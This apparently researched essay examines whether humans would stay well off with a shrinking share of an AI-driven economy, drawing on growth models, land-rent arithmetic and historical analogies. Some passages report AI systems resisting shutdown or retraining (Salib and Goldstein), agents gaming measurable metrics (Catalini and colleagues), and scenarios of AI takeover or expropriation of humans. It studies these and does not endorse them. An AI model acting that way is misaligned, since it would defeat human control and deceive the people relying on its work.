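# Would a Tiny Share of a Huge AI Economy Be Enough for Humans?

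## What the objection says, and the growth model behind it

The tiny-slice objection responds to the worry that once artificial intelligence can do people's jobs, firms will replace workers with AI systems that cost less and do more. Most people live on wages, so they would lose income, and the human share of the economy (the fraction of total wealth or income that belongs to humans rather than AI systems) would fall towards zero. Those who raise the objection usually accept this, but deny that it has to make anyone poor. As long as the economy grows faster than the human share falls, the amount that humans own keeps rising. For example, one per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times everything people have now.

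Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and governments have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. If AI systems gradually take over those roles, institutions gradually lose their reasons to look after people. Humans could end up without influence even if no AI system rebels or seizes anything.

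### Shares and amounts

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. The human share is the part that goes to humans, whether as wages or as income from assets. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at around 60 per cent for over a century, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017) shows it falling. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation, because it does a worker's job but somebody owns it and can buy more of it. Its earnings therefore go to an owner. If humans owned every machine, the labour share could fall to zero while the human share stayed at 100 per cent. The human share falls only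 if AI systems come to own things themselves, or control them in a way that amounts to owning them.

Neither fraction determines absolute wealth, meaning how much humans can buy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay on automation and wages, gives an example. Non-Italians collectively earn far more than Italians, yet Italians earn higher wages than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

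Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction in different terms. In relative disempowerment, humans keep a great deal of purchasing power but lose their influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the milder outcome is possible, since people might keep gaining from growth through shares, government redistribution or a basic income even as wages vanish. But they still call it "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose. So if the tiny-slice objection succeeded, it would rule out absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment, which is roughly the case where humanity is rich but has a vanishing share of the economy.

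### Hanson's version

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued along these lines since the 1990s. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expects machines with human-level minds, most likely software copies of scanned human brains, and an economy that grows many times faster than ours. Human labour would stop earning most of the income, but people who own real estate, or businesses that build and supply the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. "Any small part of this wealth should allow humans to live comfortably somewhere," Hanson concludes. The word "somewhere" matters because the machines would crowd into dense cities where most humans could not pay the rent.

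In this picture, the number of machines grows even faster than the economy, so wealth per machine falls until each machine earns just enough for a tiny body, a few watts of power and a network connection. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, summarized what he and Hanson agreed on as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon held that more people bring more ideas and more wealth, and Thomas Malthus held that population growth pushes living standards down to subsistence. On Caplan's account, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages. Commenters on the Econlib (2011) post objected that land rents would soar and that many people might own no robots.

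Hanson was still saying much the same in 2016. *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016) records his forecast that all humans must retire but "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". He added that this era might last only a year or two, and that he did not know what would follow.

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is a more recent version that goes further. It expects wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become vastly better off anyway, because even a small holding of capital would pay for a comfortable life. It cites Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. It estimates that if GDP rose tenfold and American tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize,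 works to automate labour, so it has an interest in the prospect looking attractive.) Qatar does show that a small minority can live well off other people's work, but its citizens also have a state that reserves most of its benefits for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that humans would keep a state like that.

### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a draft from 1998, starts from a standard textbook model of growth and changes it as little as possible. Output depends on technology and three inputs:

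Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories and roads to education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If α = 0.25, one per cent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a per cent.

Hanson changes the labour term to L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a human's job. Ordinary computers enter the formula by multiplication, so more of them make each worker more valuable. Intelligent machines are added to human labour, so each new one competes with all the other workers.

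While intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building, U is zero and wages rise with output per person, which is the familiar experience of the last two centuries. As computers get cheaper, a point comes at which investors can make as much by buying a machine worker as by buying an ordinary computer. From then on the two must earn the same return, since otherwise investors would switch from one to the other. In the model that return, and with it the wage, is

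wage = (I − gP) · P

where P is the price of a computer, I is the interest rate and gP is the growth rate of the price, a negative number because prices are falling. The owner of a machine has to cover the interest on the money tied up in it and also the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, interest is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. The machine must then earn about $45,000 a year. Two years later an equally good machine costs $50,000 and has to earn only half as much, and a human who does the same job cannot charge more than the machine does. Wages fall in step with computer prices, and Hanson notes that they might well drop below what a human needs to survive.

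The same switch speeds up growth. Writing gY, gA and gH for the growth rates of output, technology and the human population, the model gives

gY = (gA + h·gH − c·gP) / (1 − β − c)

where h is the weight on human labour and c is the weight on computers. Before machines replace people, h = α and c = γ. Afterwards h = 0 and c = α + γ: labour's whole weight has moved from a human population that grows slowly to machines that get cheaper quickly.

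Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5 per cent a year, general technological progress of 1 per cent, and computer prices that halve every two years. Before the switch, the top of the fraction is about 0.021 and the bottom 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. After the switch, the top is about 0.104 and the bottom 0.23, so the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months.

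The exact doubling time deserves little trust. If people keep some jobs because customers like being served by a person, and human labour retains a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and wages rise with output again. If the three exponents are a fifth larger, the doubling time is under six months. Hanson also cited a projection from past economic history, with large uncertainty, that the economy would jump to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, but no such jump happened that year. Under either set of assumptions, the size of the human population no longer limits growth where machines can fill most jobs and firms can make more machines at will.

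Falling wages are a less certain result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model in which computing power can eventually do all valuable work. There too the labour share goes to zero and most income goes to the owners of computing power, yet total wages never drop below their level before AI. If some workers withdrew into a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. A competitive economy would already have made that move if it were profitable, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high. The two models differ in their returns to scale. In Restrepo's, doubling every input doubles output, and an extra unit of computing power keeps its value however much of it there is. In Hanson's, doubling every input less than doubles output, and each further machine worker adds less. Restrepo's result also requires computing power and human skill to be the only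 scarce resources, since people in the AI-free zone would otherwise have to compete with the AI economy for things like land.

### What the model assumes about humans

None of these equations contains a human share. Hanson adds it separately, remarking that income per person may rise rapidly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". When he later works out how many hours people would choose to work, he again assumes that a person owns a constant fraction of total output. If the fraction stays constant, human income grows as fast as the economy, but the model assumes this and has no mechanism that would make it happen.

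Keeping the share constant would take some effort. If the economy doubles every 18 months, so does the value of its capital, and a group can keep its fraction only by owning the same fraction of everything new. People who live off their capital and spend more of the proceeds than other owners do will see their share shrink. Edhan and Hellman add a reason to think that growth would continue without them. Early on, investors in automation may still need workers' savings. Past a point they call breakaway, savings from the income of capital and artificial labour are enough to pay for further automation, and growth no longer depends on whether workers invest.

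A constant fraction is more than the objection strictly needs, though. It can survive a falling share if four conditions hold.

1. The human share must fall more slowly than the economy grows. At Hanson's 45 per cent, the economy becomes about 90 times larger in ten years. If the human share halves every two years, it ends the decade at a thirty-second of its starting value, and humans are still nearly three times richer. If it halves every year, they have lost nine-tenths of what they had. The outcome depends on leakage, the part of newly created wealth that goes to AI systems instead of the existing human owners.

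2. The economy must be able to produce more of the goods that people need. Output in the model is one all-purpose good, so ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything. That is not true of a fixed resource such as land on Earth.

3. Governments, courts and the AI systems themselves must honour human property claims. The growth equation is no help here, because a factory or a data centre adds just as much to output after someone has taken it from its owner.

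4. The people in question must own something. "Humans" in the model are a single owner with a single fraction, and an enormous average is compatible with millions of people who have nothing. Barnett and colleagues concede that those with negligible capital might starve, though they think the risk small in rich democracies. Hanson makes a similar point on his blog, Overcoming Bias: most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and without charity or insurance "they might starve". His remedy is to split ordinary index funds into two assets, one that pays out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs and one that pays out only if it does not, and to sell the first kind to workers. He estimates that covering a $30,000 job against a one per cent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. He also reports that, of the many people he knows who worry about AI, he has yet to persuade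 one to work on it.

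## What economic theory says about a falling share and fixed resources

### Leakage and dilution

Even if humans own everything when the AI boom begins, they can lose nearly all of their share without anyone taking what they already own. Suppose AI systems capture 1 per cent of what human capital earns in each round of growth, and keep all the earnings on the capital they accumulate. The human share then shrinks by a constant factor each round and, given enough rounds, approaches zero.

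Owners would find it hard to keep every gain from their AI systems, because they would have to charge each system exactly what each opportunity was worth to it, and in a fast-changing economy they would not know that value. Whoever runs a new kind of business usually understands it better than the people who finance it, and keeps part of the profit. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, expects sufficiently intelligent machines to earn "agency rents" of this sort.

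The size of the leak matters more than whether there is one. If 1 per cent leaks, the human share loses half a per cent of its value each time the economy doubles. The share would lose half its value only after 138 doublings, and no planet could hold an economy that large.

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the leak is far larger. Half of the new wealth earned on human assets goes to AI systems, which also keep everything their own assets earn. If humans start with all the wealth and total wealth doubles ten times, human wealth grows 1.5-fold with each doubling.

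| Doublings | Total wealth | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.1 | 31.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 25.6 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 512 | 38.4 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 57.7 | 5.6% |

Humans end up with 5.6 per cent of the total and 58 times their original wealth. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's 1998 model, this takes 15 years.

The tiny-slice objection passes this test, and it would pass with other numbers too. Leakage is a fraction of new wealth, so as long as it stays below 100 per cent, humans keep some of each gain and grow richer. They would grow poorer only if they also lost old wealth, either by spending it or because it wore out. Humans who consume half of the gains they keep finish only nine times richer, with 0.9 per cent of the total, and those who consume more than the gains they keep get poorer every round. If computers lose half their value every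 two years, an owner who collects too little to replace them ends up with less than before, however fast the economy grows.

### Why would AI systems own anything?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that much income would leak away from humans. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he replies to Kulveit and colleagues that if neither humans nor AI systems earn wages, all income is income from capital, and the owners of capital are human. He also doesn't see why competition would force owners to give up that income, since a person can let AI systems run a business with no oversight and still keep the profits.

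If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson thinks that copying may push those wages down to subsistence, as Hanson also expects. Korinek's model shows how this could benefit humans. It treats people and machines alike as agents that use up resources and multiply when they get more than they need to maintain themselves:

Y = T^α · (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

In the model, humans and machines produce output using a fixed resource such as land or energy. In the steady state that is best for humans, each machine earns bare subsistence, while humans receive their own wages plus all the rent on the fixed resource. Korinek says this could mean either that humans own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke".

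Davidson concludes that human income from capital would dominate AI income, but this does not follow from low wages alone, because a vast number of poor workers can together earn most of an economy's income. In Korinek's formula, rent is a fraction α of output, and if α is 5 per cent, most of the other 95 per cent goes on keeping machines running. Subsistence wages do, however, stop dilution, because AI systems that spend everything on electricity and hardware accumulate no wealth.

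Davidson also replies that states could tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to humans. In the illustration above, if a government takes 10 per cent of AI systems' gains each round and gives it to humans, the human share stops falling at about 18 per cent. With a 50 per cent tax, it settles at two-thirds. Even a small tax has a large effect because it applies to all AI gains, whereas the leak applies only to gains on what humans still own. But a government would have to choose to collect the tax, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state which no longer needs its citizens would do so.

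Davidson also tries to make the strongest opposing case, and finds it more convincing than he expected. People might hand resources to AI systems to gain an edge over other people, and then come to believe that it is fine for an AI to spend those resources on its own goals. Humanity's total share would shrink even though each person had gained an advantage over others. People who objected would use AI less, so they would own less and less of the economy. Davidson still thinks it is about ten times more likely that a few humans end up with everything, or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, than that all humans lose power after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

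Humans can also lose wealth without any AI system owning it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes AI agents that use real resources to produce work that scores well on what firms can measure but is not what anyone wanted. Firms deploy the agents anyway because checking their work costs too much. Economic statistics would count this output like any other, so a 58-fold rise in measured wealth could leave people much less than 58 times better off.

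### Two economies side by side

The illustration assumes that humans own part of the fast-growing economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a future in which they do not. In its dual human–AI economy, AI systems control their own earnings but respect human property, and humans and AI systems build up machines and buildings in parallel. The human part uses human workers, human-owned capital and perhaps some AI tools. It is nearly stagnant compared with the AI part, which captures "all effects of the growth acceleration".

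Nobody has to become poor in this scenario, but the human part of the economy need not grow as fast as the whole. Suppose the human part grows at 2 per cent a year while the whole economy doubles every 18 months. After 15 years humans are about a third richer, compared with 58 times richer in the earlier illustration. That is roughly what people would have expected without AI, and far less than the enormous and rising amount described in the objection.

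Growiec and colleagues describe the dual economy but do not derive it. Their framework specifies the technology and deliberately leaves preferences and markets open. The technology puts human owners of physical capital in a strong position, since capital such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck and its share of income tends to 100 per cent. If humans could lend their capital to AI firms or buy shares in them, they would earn the fast economy's returns. The human part can therefore stagnate only if something prevents such investments. For example, AI firms might finance themselves entirely from their own profits and never sell shares to humans.

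### Bidding for land

If the illustration also includes a fixed amount of land, and humans and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on renting it, total spending on land rises 1,024-fold over the ten doublings, and so do rents. Human income rises only 58-fold, so humans can rent just 5.6 per cent of the land. If they need a tenth of it to live, they have barely enough after the eighth doubling and too little after the ninth, even though they can then buy 38 times as many manufactured goods as at the start.

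In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson wrote that only absolute income matters for many purposes, but that other people's richer descendants may outbid yours for sea-view property, which is scarce and widely wanted. Horses did far worse when cars arrived, because most could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep. Hanson argued that modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many human descendants alive, since interest rates have long been high and wages are well above subsistence.

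That works indefinitely only if savings grow as fast as rents, and leakage prevents this. A family that could at first rent a hundred times the land it needs could rent less than six times what it needs after ten doublings. It would still be comfortable, but its margin would shrink by a quarter with each further doubling.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same contest over energy and raw materials. They add that businesses might stop making resource-intensive goods for humans because AI customers would pay more, even as virtual entertainment becomes almost free. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he expects a possibly long and comfortable period before the economy has doubled enough times to make land or power scarce. He also concedes that keeping humans alive may be very cheap, and that he has no decisive argument that they would fail to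 keep some small rent.

The illustration is too harsh in one respect, because people who were short of land would spend more of their income on it. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of all income. If AI systems spend 5 per cent of their income on land, humans can still rent their tenth after ten doublings by spending about 9 per cent of theirs. They can keep renting it until the nineteenth doubling, when even their entire income would not be enough. At Hanson's pace, this postpones the shortage by 15 years.

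But the 5 per cent may not last. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that when production needs several inputs that cannot easily replace one another, the slowest-growing input eventually limits the growth of the whole economy, and its share of income tends to 100 per cent. If land or energy became that input, AI systems would also spend nearly everything on it, and humans could no longer gain an advantage by spending a larger fraction. But growth would also slow, because output could rise only as fast as the supply of land or the technology for using it. The conditions that make land ruinously expensive would therefore also end the economy's rapid doublings and the rapid dilution of the human share.

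### Models that include land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land to a standard production function:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour, including AI labour, K is capital and W is land. Because land cannot grow with the other two, each extra worker adds less output, as in Hanson's model. Better technology, A, can more than offset this for a long time, but not for ever, because growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Once technology stops improving, adding AI systems lowers wages until they reach the cost of running an AI, which may need less energy than a person. Land that could grow food is used for computer hardware instead, and food becomes expensive. Barnett estimated a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance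 within 100.

That forecast covers only wages. Barnett, who co-wrote the optimistic *Life after work*, notes that people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity. In his formula, landowners also receive a constant fraction c of output, so their income rises with the economy even as wages collapse.

Korinek reaches a bleaker result. As machines become more productive over the long run, human wages and human numbers both tend towards zero, with three exceptions:

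1. AI systems have no property rights, so humans keep all the rents.
2. AI systems have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods.
3. AI systems cannot do without something that only human labour can make.

Hanson made a point similar to the second exception when he observed that richer neighbours who prefer mountain views leave more of the coast for you. An AI has no use for topsoil or a beach, but it does need electricity and somewhere to put solar panels. The first exception looks stricter than necessary. In Korinek's simplest formula, humans who kept even a tenth of the land would collect a tenth of the rent, which grows with output. The bleak result therefore seems to require that humans lose their land as well as their jobs.

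Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, questions whether rents would rise at all. Buyers in this model own a fixed stock of basic resources, M. Some of it goes into producing an automated good, and they consume the rest directly. They also bid against one another for a fixed amount of land, which uses up none of M. In equilibrium,

total land rent = (β/γ) · (M − spending on the automated good)

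where β measures how much buyers value land and γ how much they value the resources they consume directly. If automation makes the good cheaper and buyers end up spending less on it, they have more left with which to bid for land, and rents rise. If the lower price leads them to buy so much more that their total spending on it goes up, rents fall. An AI economy with an endless appetite for cheap computing could thus leave land cheaper than before. The weak point is that Song's automated good takes no land to produce, whereas computing needs data centres and power stations.

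### Smaller needs, more room and who owns the land

The assumption that humans need a tenth of the land is arbitrary, and they could probably manage with far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need a little under a trillion watts of food energy, about a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Even if indoor food production wasted 99 per cent of the energy, a thousandth of that sunlight would be enough. In the illustration, the human share does not fall that low until about the 24th doubling, when the economy is 17 million times its original size. People want land for more than food, but whether they can feed themselves determines whether their disempowerment is relative or absolute.

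AI systems could also expand into space. Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that a conflict over energy, land and minerals might not arise if the AI economy operated entirely off Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, but that is only 31 doublings, which would take less than 50 years if energy use grew at Hanson's pace. Building in orbit would also have to be cheaper for AI systems than outbidding people for resources on Earth.

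Ownership protects humans better than either of these, because nobody can outbid a landowner who does not want to sell. Song's model gives a formula for how much land a group ends up using:

share of land used = (1 − δ) · share of other purchasing power + δ · share of land owned

where δ is the fraction of their remaining budget that people spend on land. Let δ be 5 per cent, and let humans own all the land but only 5.6 per cent of everything else. They then use about 10 per cent of the land themselves and rent the rest to AI systems, because they would rather have the money. They could take it back whenever they liked. And if they lost everything except the land, 5 per cent of an economy 1,024 times larger would still be 51 times the whole of their original income.

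Owners can still sell their land. A family that accepts an enormous offer and invests the proceeds in assets whose returns grow more slowly than rents becomes a tenant whose rent takes up a growing share of its income. Taxes could also force a sale. Growiec and colleagues report that economists like land taxes because nobody can move land abroad or make less of it, and the proposals they survey would use the money to help people. But a tax on market value would be based on what an AI firm would pay for the site, so a high rate could drive out the people it was meant to support. A government could also take the land. Duvenaud imagines officials who come to consider it "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could run millions of digital minds.

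## What history suggests about property and bargaining power

Land, shares, bonds and pensions protect their owners only while somebody enforces the owners' claims. The tiny-slice objection therefore depends on whether anyone in an AI economy would enforce the claims of people who no longer do any of its work.

### A law that machines also need

In 2009 Hanson compared humans in an AI economy to people choosing a country to retire to. Sensible retirees want low prices, company they like and protection from thieves. They don't look for a place where the locals are short, sickly and stupid, or study surveys of the locals' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future machines in the same way. While humans still have skills to sell, they should want capable, law-abiding machines to trade with. Once they have none, they mainly need machines that respect property. He expects humans to be safe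 if the law that protects them is the same law machines use to keep the peace among themselves.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson explains why a law shared by humans and machines might hold. He proposes strictly enforcing the contracts people use to save for old age and leave bequests. If machines come to depend on similar contracts, any that robbed human pensioners would give every machine a reason to doubt that its own savings were safe, and would endanger a legal order the robbers also need.

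The retirees could still lose everything through legal means. A reader of Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AI entities voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize only the oxygen-breathers already alive. Hanson himself had acknowledged that immigrants who can vote might overturn the laws that help the natives prosper.

A society can also enforce property rights strictly among its own members while ignoring those of outsiders. European settlers in the Americas took indigenous land while upholding contracts and land titles among themselves, and their own legal order did not collapse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome he can foresee. The case does not refute Hanson, because his condition that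 both groups live under one law was not met. But it suggests that the condition is hard to meet when the stronger group can easily tell who belongs to the weaker one.

### Giving AI systems a stake

One way to make machines need the law is to give them rights under it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer gains by shutting the system down or retraining it. A sufficiently capable system would gain by resisting, because otherwise it would achieve none of its goals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

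Threatening to punish an AI system adds little if it already expects to be shut down, and a promise to leave it running is hard to believe because humans could break the promise later. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless because, as Salib told Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce a contract in which humans sell an AI system computing time in return for, say, a cancer treatment. Each deal is small, but the two sides can keep trading, while they can fight a decisive war only once, so over enough deals the expected gains from trade exceed the spoils of war.

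Salib accepts that the model fails if an AI system is so strong that it risks little by fighting. The model also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than most people think, because of comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive partner can still be worth trading with. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works through an example to show the principle's limits. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of each, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

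Both countries gain from trade, but the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive. If Freedonia could earn more from their land than their labour is worth, it would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, notes that trading with Native Americans was not always more profitable for Europeans than displacing them.

People who live on dividends are more exposed than people who work, because an attacker who kills a worker loses the work, whereas stolen capital stays productive. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights also weakens another protection. In Korinek's model, humans could keep all the rents if AI systems had no property rights, but granting those rights would let some of the rents go to AI systems. Defenders can reply that South Korea grew rich by trading with a far larger American economy,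 and that humans could do the same with a larger AI economy. The proposal makes a falling human share more likely in exchange for a better chance of peace, which may be a good bargain.

### Many generations in one lifetime

Even if conflict is rare, peace may not last long enough to protect human owners. Caplan (2016), in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, considers ems, Hanson's term for software copies of human brains. Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Ems would also think so fast that they would live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a very high risk in each human generation.

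Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of ems attacking humans is 0.1 per cent in each year that the ems experience. If ems lived at human speed, the risk over an 80-year human life would be about 8 per cent. At 1,000 times human speed, they experience 1,000 years in every calendar year, and the risk in that one year is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

This assumes that the risk stays constant. Caplan expects it to rise, because within a few generations ems would have their own identity and social networks. Hanson's argument about entrenched contracts implies that it would fall. If the annual risk fell by 1 per cent with each peaceful year, the total risk would never exceed 10 per cent. Part of the risk may also accumulate over calendar time rather than em time, since weapons and factories do not speed up along with thought.

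Caplan limits the argument to AI systems with human-like psychology. If the systems are psychologically robot-like, he expects humans to keep their property and stay in charge of politics and business.

### Landowners and samurai

European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but these advantages did not keep them on top. Industrialists came to own the factories and railways, and overtook the landowners within a century or two. A mill owner could start with a small loan and buy a second mill with the profits from the first, without needing an aristocrat's money. Landlords knew how much wheat a field would yield but not how much a factory there would earn, so they could not charge the land's full value in rent, and some of that value leaked to industrialists without any theft.

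Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett finds reassurance in the history of the aristocracy, which lost influence as a class without its members necessarily becoming worse off. The British evidence partly supports this. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death. They found that hereditary peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, long after industrialisation, and did not follow the price of farmland.

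But the aristocracy did decline. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts peers' average wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the early twentieth century and about £5 million later. They were still rich, but their average wealth had fallen by about three-quarters while the country's economy had grown several times over. Some of the recorded fall may reflect tax avoidance rather than lost wealth. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent after the Second World War, and Bond and Morton find that avoidance played a larger role than historians had thought. Other rich families also declined in the same decades, so wars and taxes probably hurt peers more than competition from industry did. Peers could also join the industrial elite by sitting on company boards and marrying into industrial families. Humans could buy shares in AI companies, but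 they could not join the new elite so easily.

The samurai, Japan's warrior class, lost something closer to what humans might lose. Carvalho mentions them because conscripted peasants with modern rifles made their swordsmanship obsolete. Samurai families had lived on hereditary stipends, paid in return for service that the state no longer needed. In 1876 the government forced them to exchange the stipends for bonds, which were worth less to most families, and inflation soon eroded the bonds' value further. Yet the reformers who did this were largely samurai themselves, and many other samurai could still work as officials, teachers and policemen.

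### Titles without control

Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can neither help set customs duties nor spend the revenue. Medieval kings could do both. Kulveit uses this example to suggest that AI-run institutions might one day collect income in the name of humans who have little say over how it is used.

Critics answer that kings lost their power by force rather than slow drift. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to kings who resisted. If so, the better parallel would be a few violent AI takeovers, after which other countries surrendered quietly. The British royal family did keep its palaces and a large income, which is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like, but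 Parliament decides how much public money the family gets.

Shareholders already have a mild version of this problem. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and they care more about it than someone who owns a tiny share of 500 companies. Shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses but do little else. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, and they might coordinate with one another better than human managers do. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to firms that didn't.

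Shareholders have still been paid, however, despite their weak control. Most people with a pension fund have never questioned a chief executive, yet their funds still receive dividends, because courts can punish managers who keep the money and companies that cheat investors find it hard to raise more. A company that finances itself from profits has less need of investors' goodwill, so its shareholders depend mainly on the courts.

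### Why governments needed their citizens

Courts depend on governments, so it matters what has made governments serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues trace several institutions to the state's need for people. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to grant political rights when they needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. They also relied on most people obeying the law without being forced, which made everyday administration possible. Elections matter too, but on this account they rest on the state's need for people, which would exist even without elections.

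Even dictators need people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse orders or join a coup, and they are more likely to do either if the government mistreats their families. AI could remove each of these checks. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it began. Citizens might keep the right to vote, but a government would have much less to fear from ignoring the result. Carvalho expects elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for displaced workers.

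Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states would lose this incentive, but he expects power to pass to a few owners, executives and officials rather than to AI systems. The difference may be small for most people's property claims.

Rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, offer a partial test because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Untaxed citizens have less reason to engage in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Such governments can neglect the rest of the population, but they don't always. Qatar, for example, pays its citizens generous pensions.

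Norway doesn't fit the pattern, because it has large oil revenues along with free elections, a big welfare state and a public fund that saves the money for future generations. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and its government still taxes wages, drafts soldiers and needs nurses and engineers. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy, partly because many oil states were autocracies before they had any oil. Norway's experience gives some hope that good institutions can survive a windfall. But even the harshest oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so none of these countries shows what a government does when it doesn't need its people at all.

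### Theft after wages end

Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether property would be less safe than it is now. Kulveit argues that once people live on capital or public payments, more depends on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution makes this worse, because a government that used to rely on its citizens for money would now have financial leverage over them. Davidson agrees about public payments but not about private capital. He replies that property already depends completely on the state, so a switch from wages to dividends cannot make it more dependent.

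Duvenaud answers that theft does more harm to people who cannot work. A worker who loses all their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In Germany in 1923, hyperinflation wiped out savings and government bonds. When the currency recovered, people who could work still had their labor to sell, but those who had retired on their savings often had nothing to sell.

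Davidson is right that a shareholder's legal position would be the same as before, but expropriation would do far more damage, and its victims would have lost the means to resist it. Workers who lose their savings can strike to put pressure on a government that depends on their output, but people who do no work would not have that leverage. Spreading savings across several countries would help against one bad government, though not against a change that affected all of them.

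### What it would cost to spare humans

A rich AI civilisation could leave humans alone while giving up very little, but its wealth would not give it a reason to do so. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Some people conclude that humans don't need bargaining power. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but compares the AI civilisation to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might leave the gap, but then humans would be relying on its concern much more than on the size of the Solar System.

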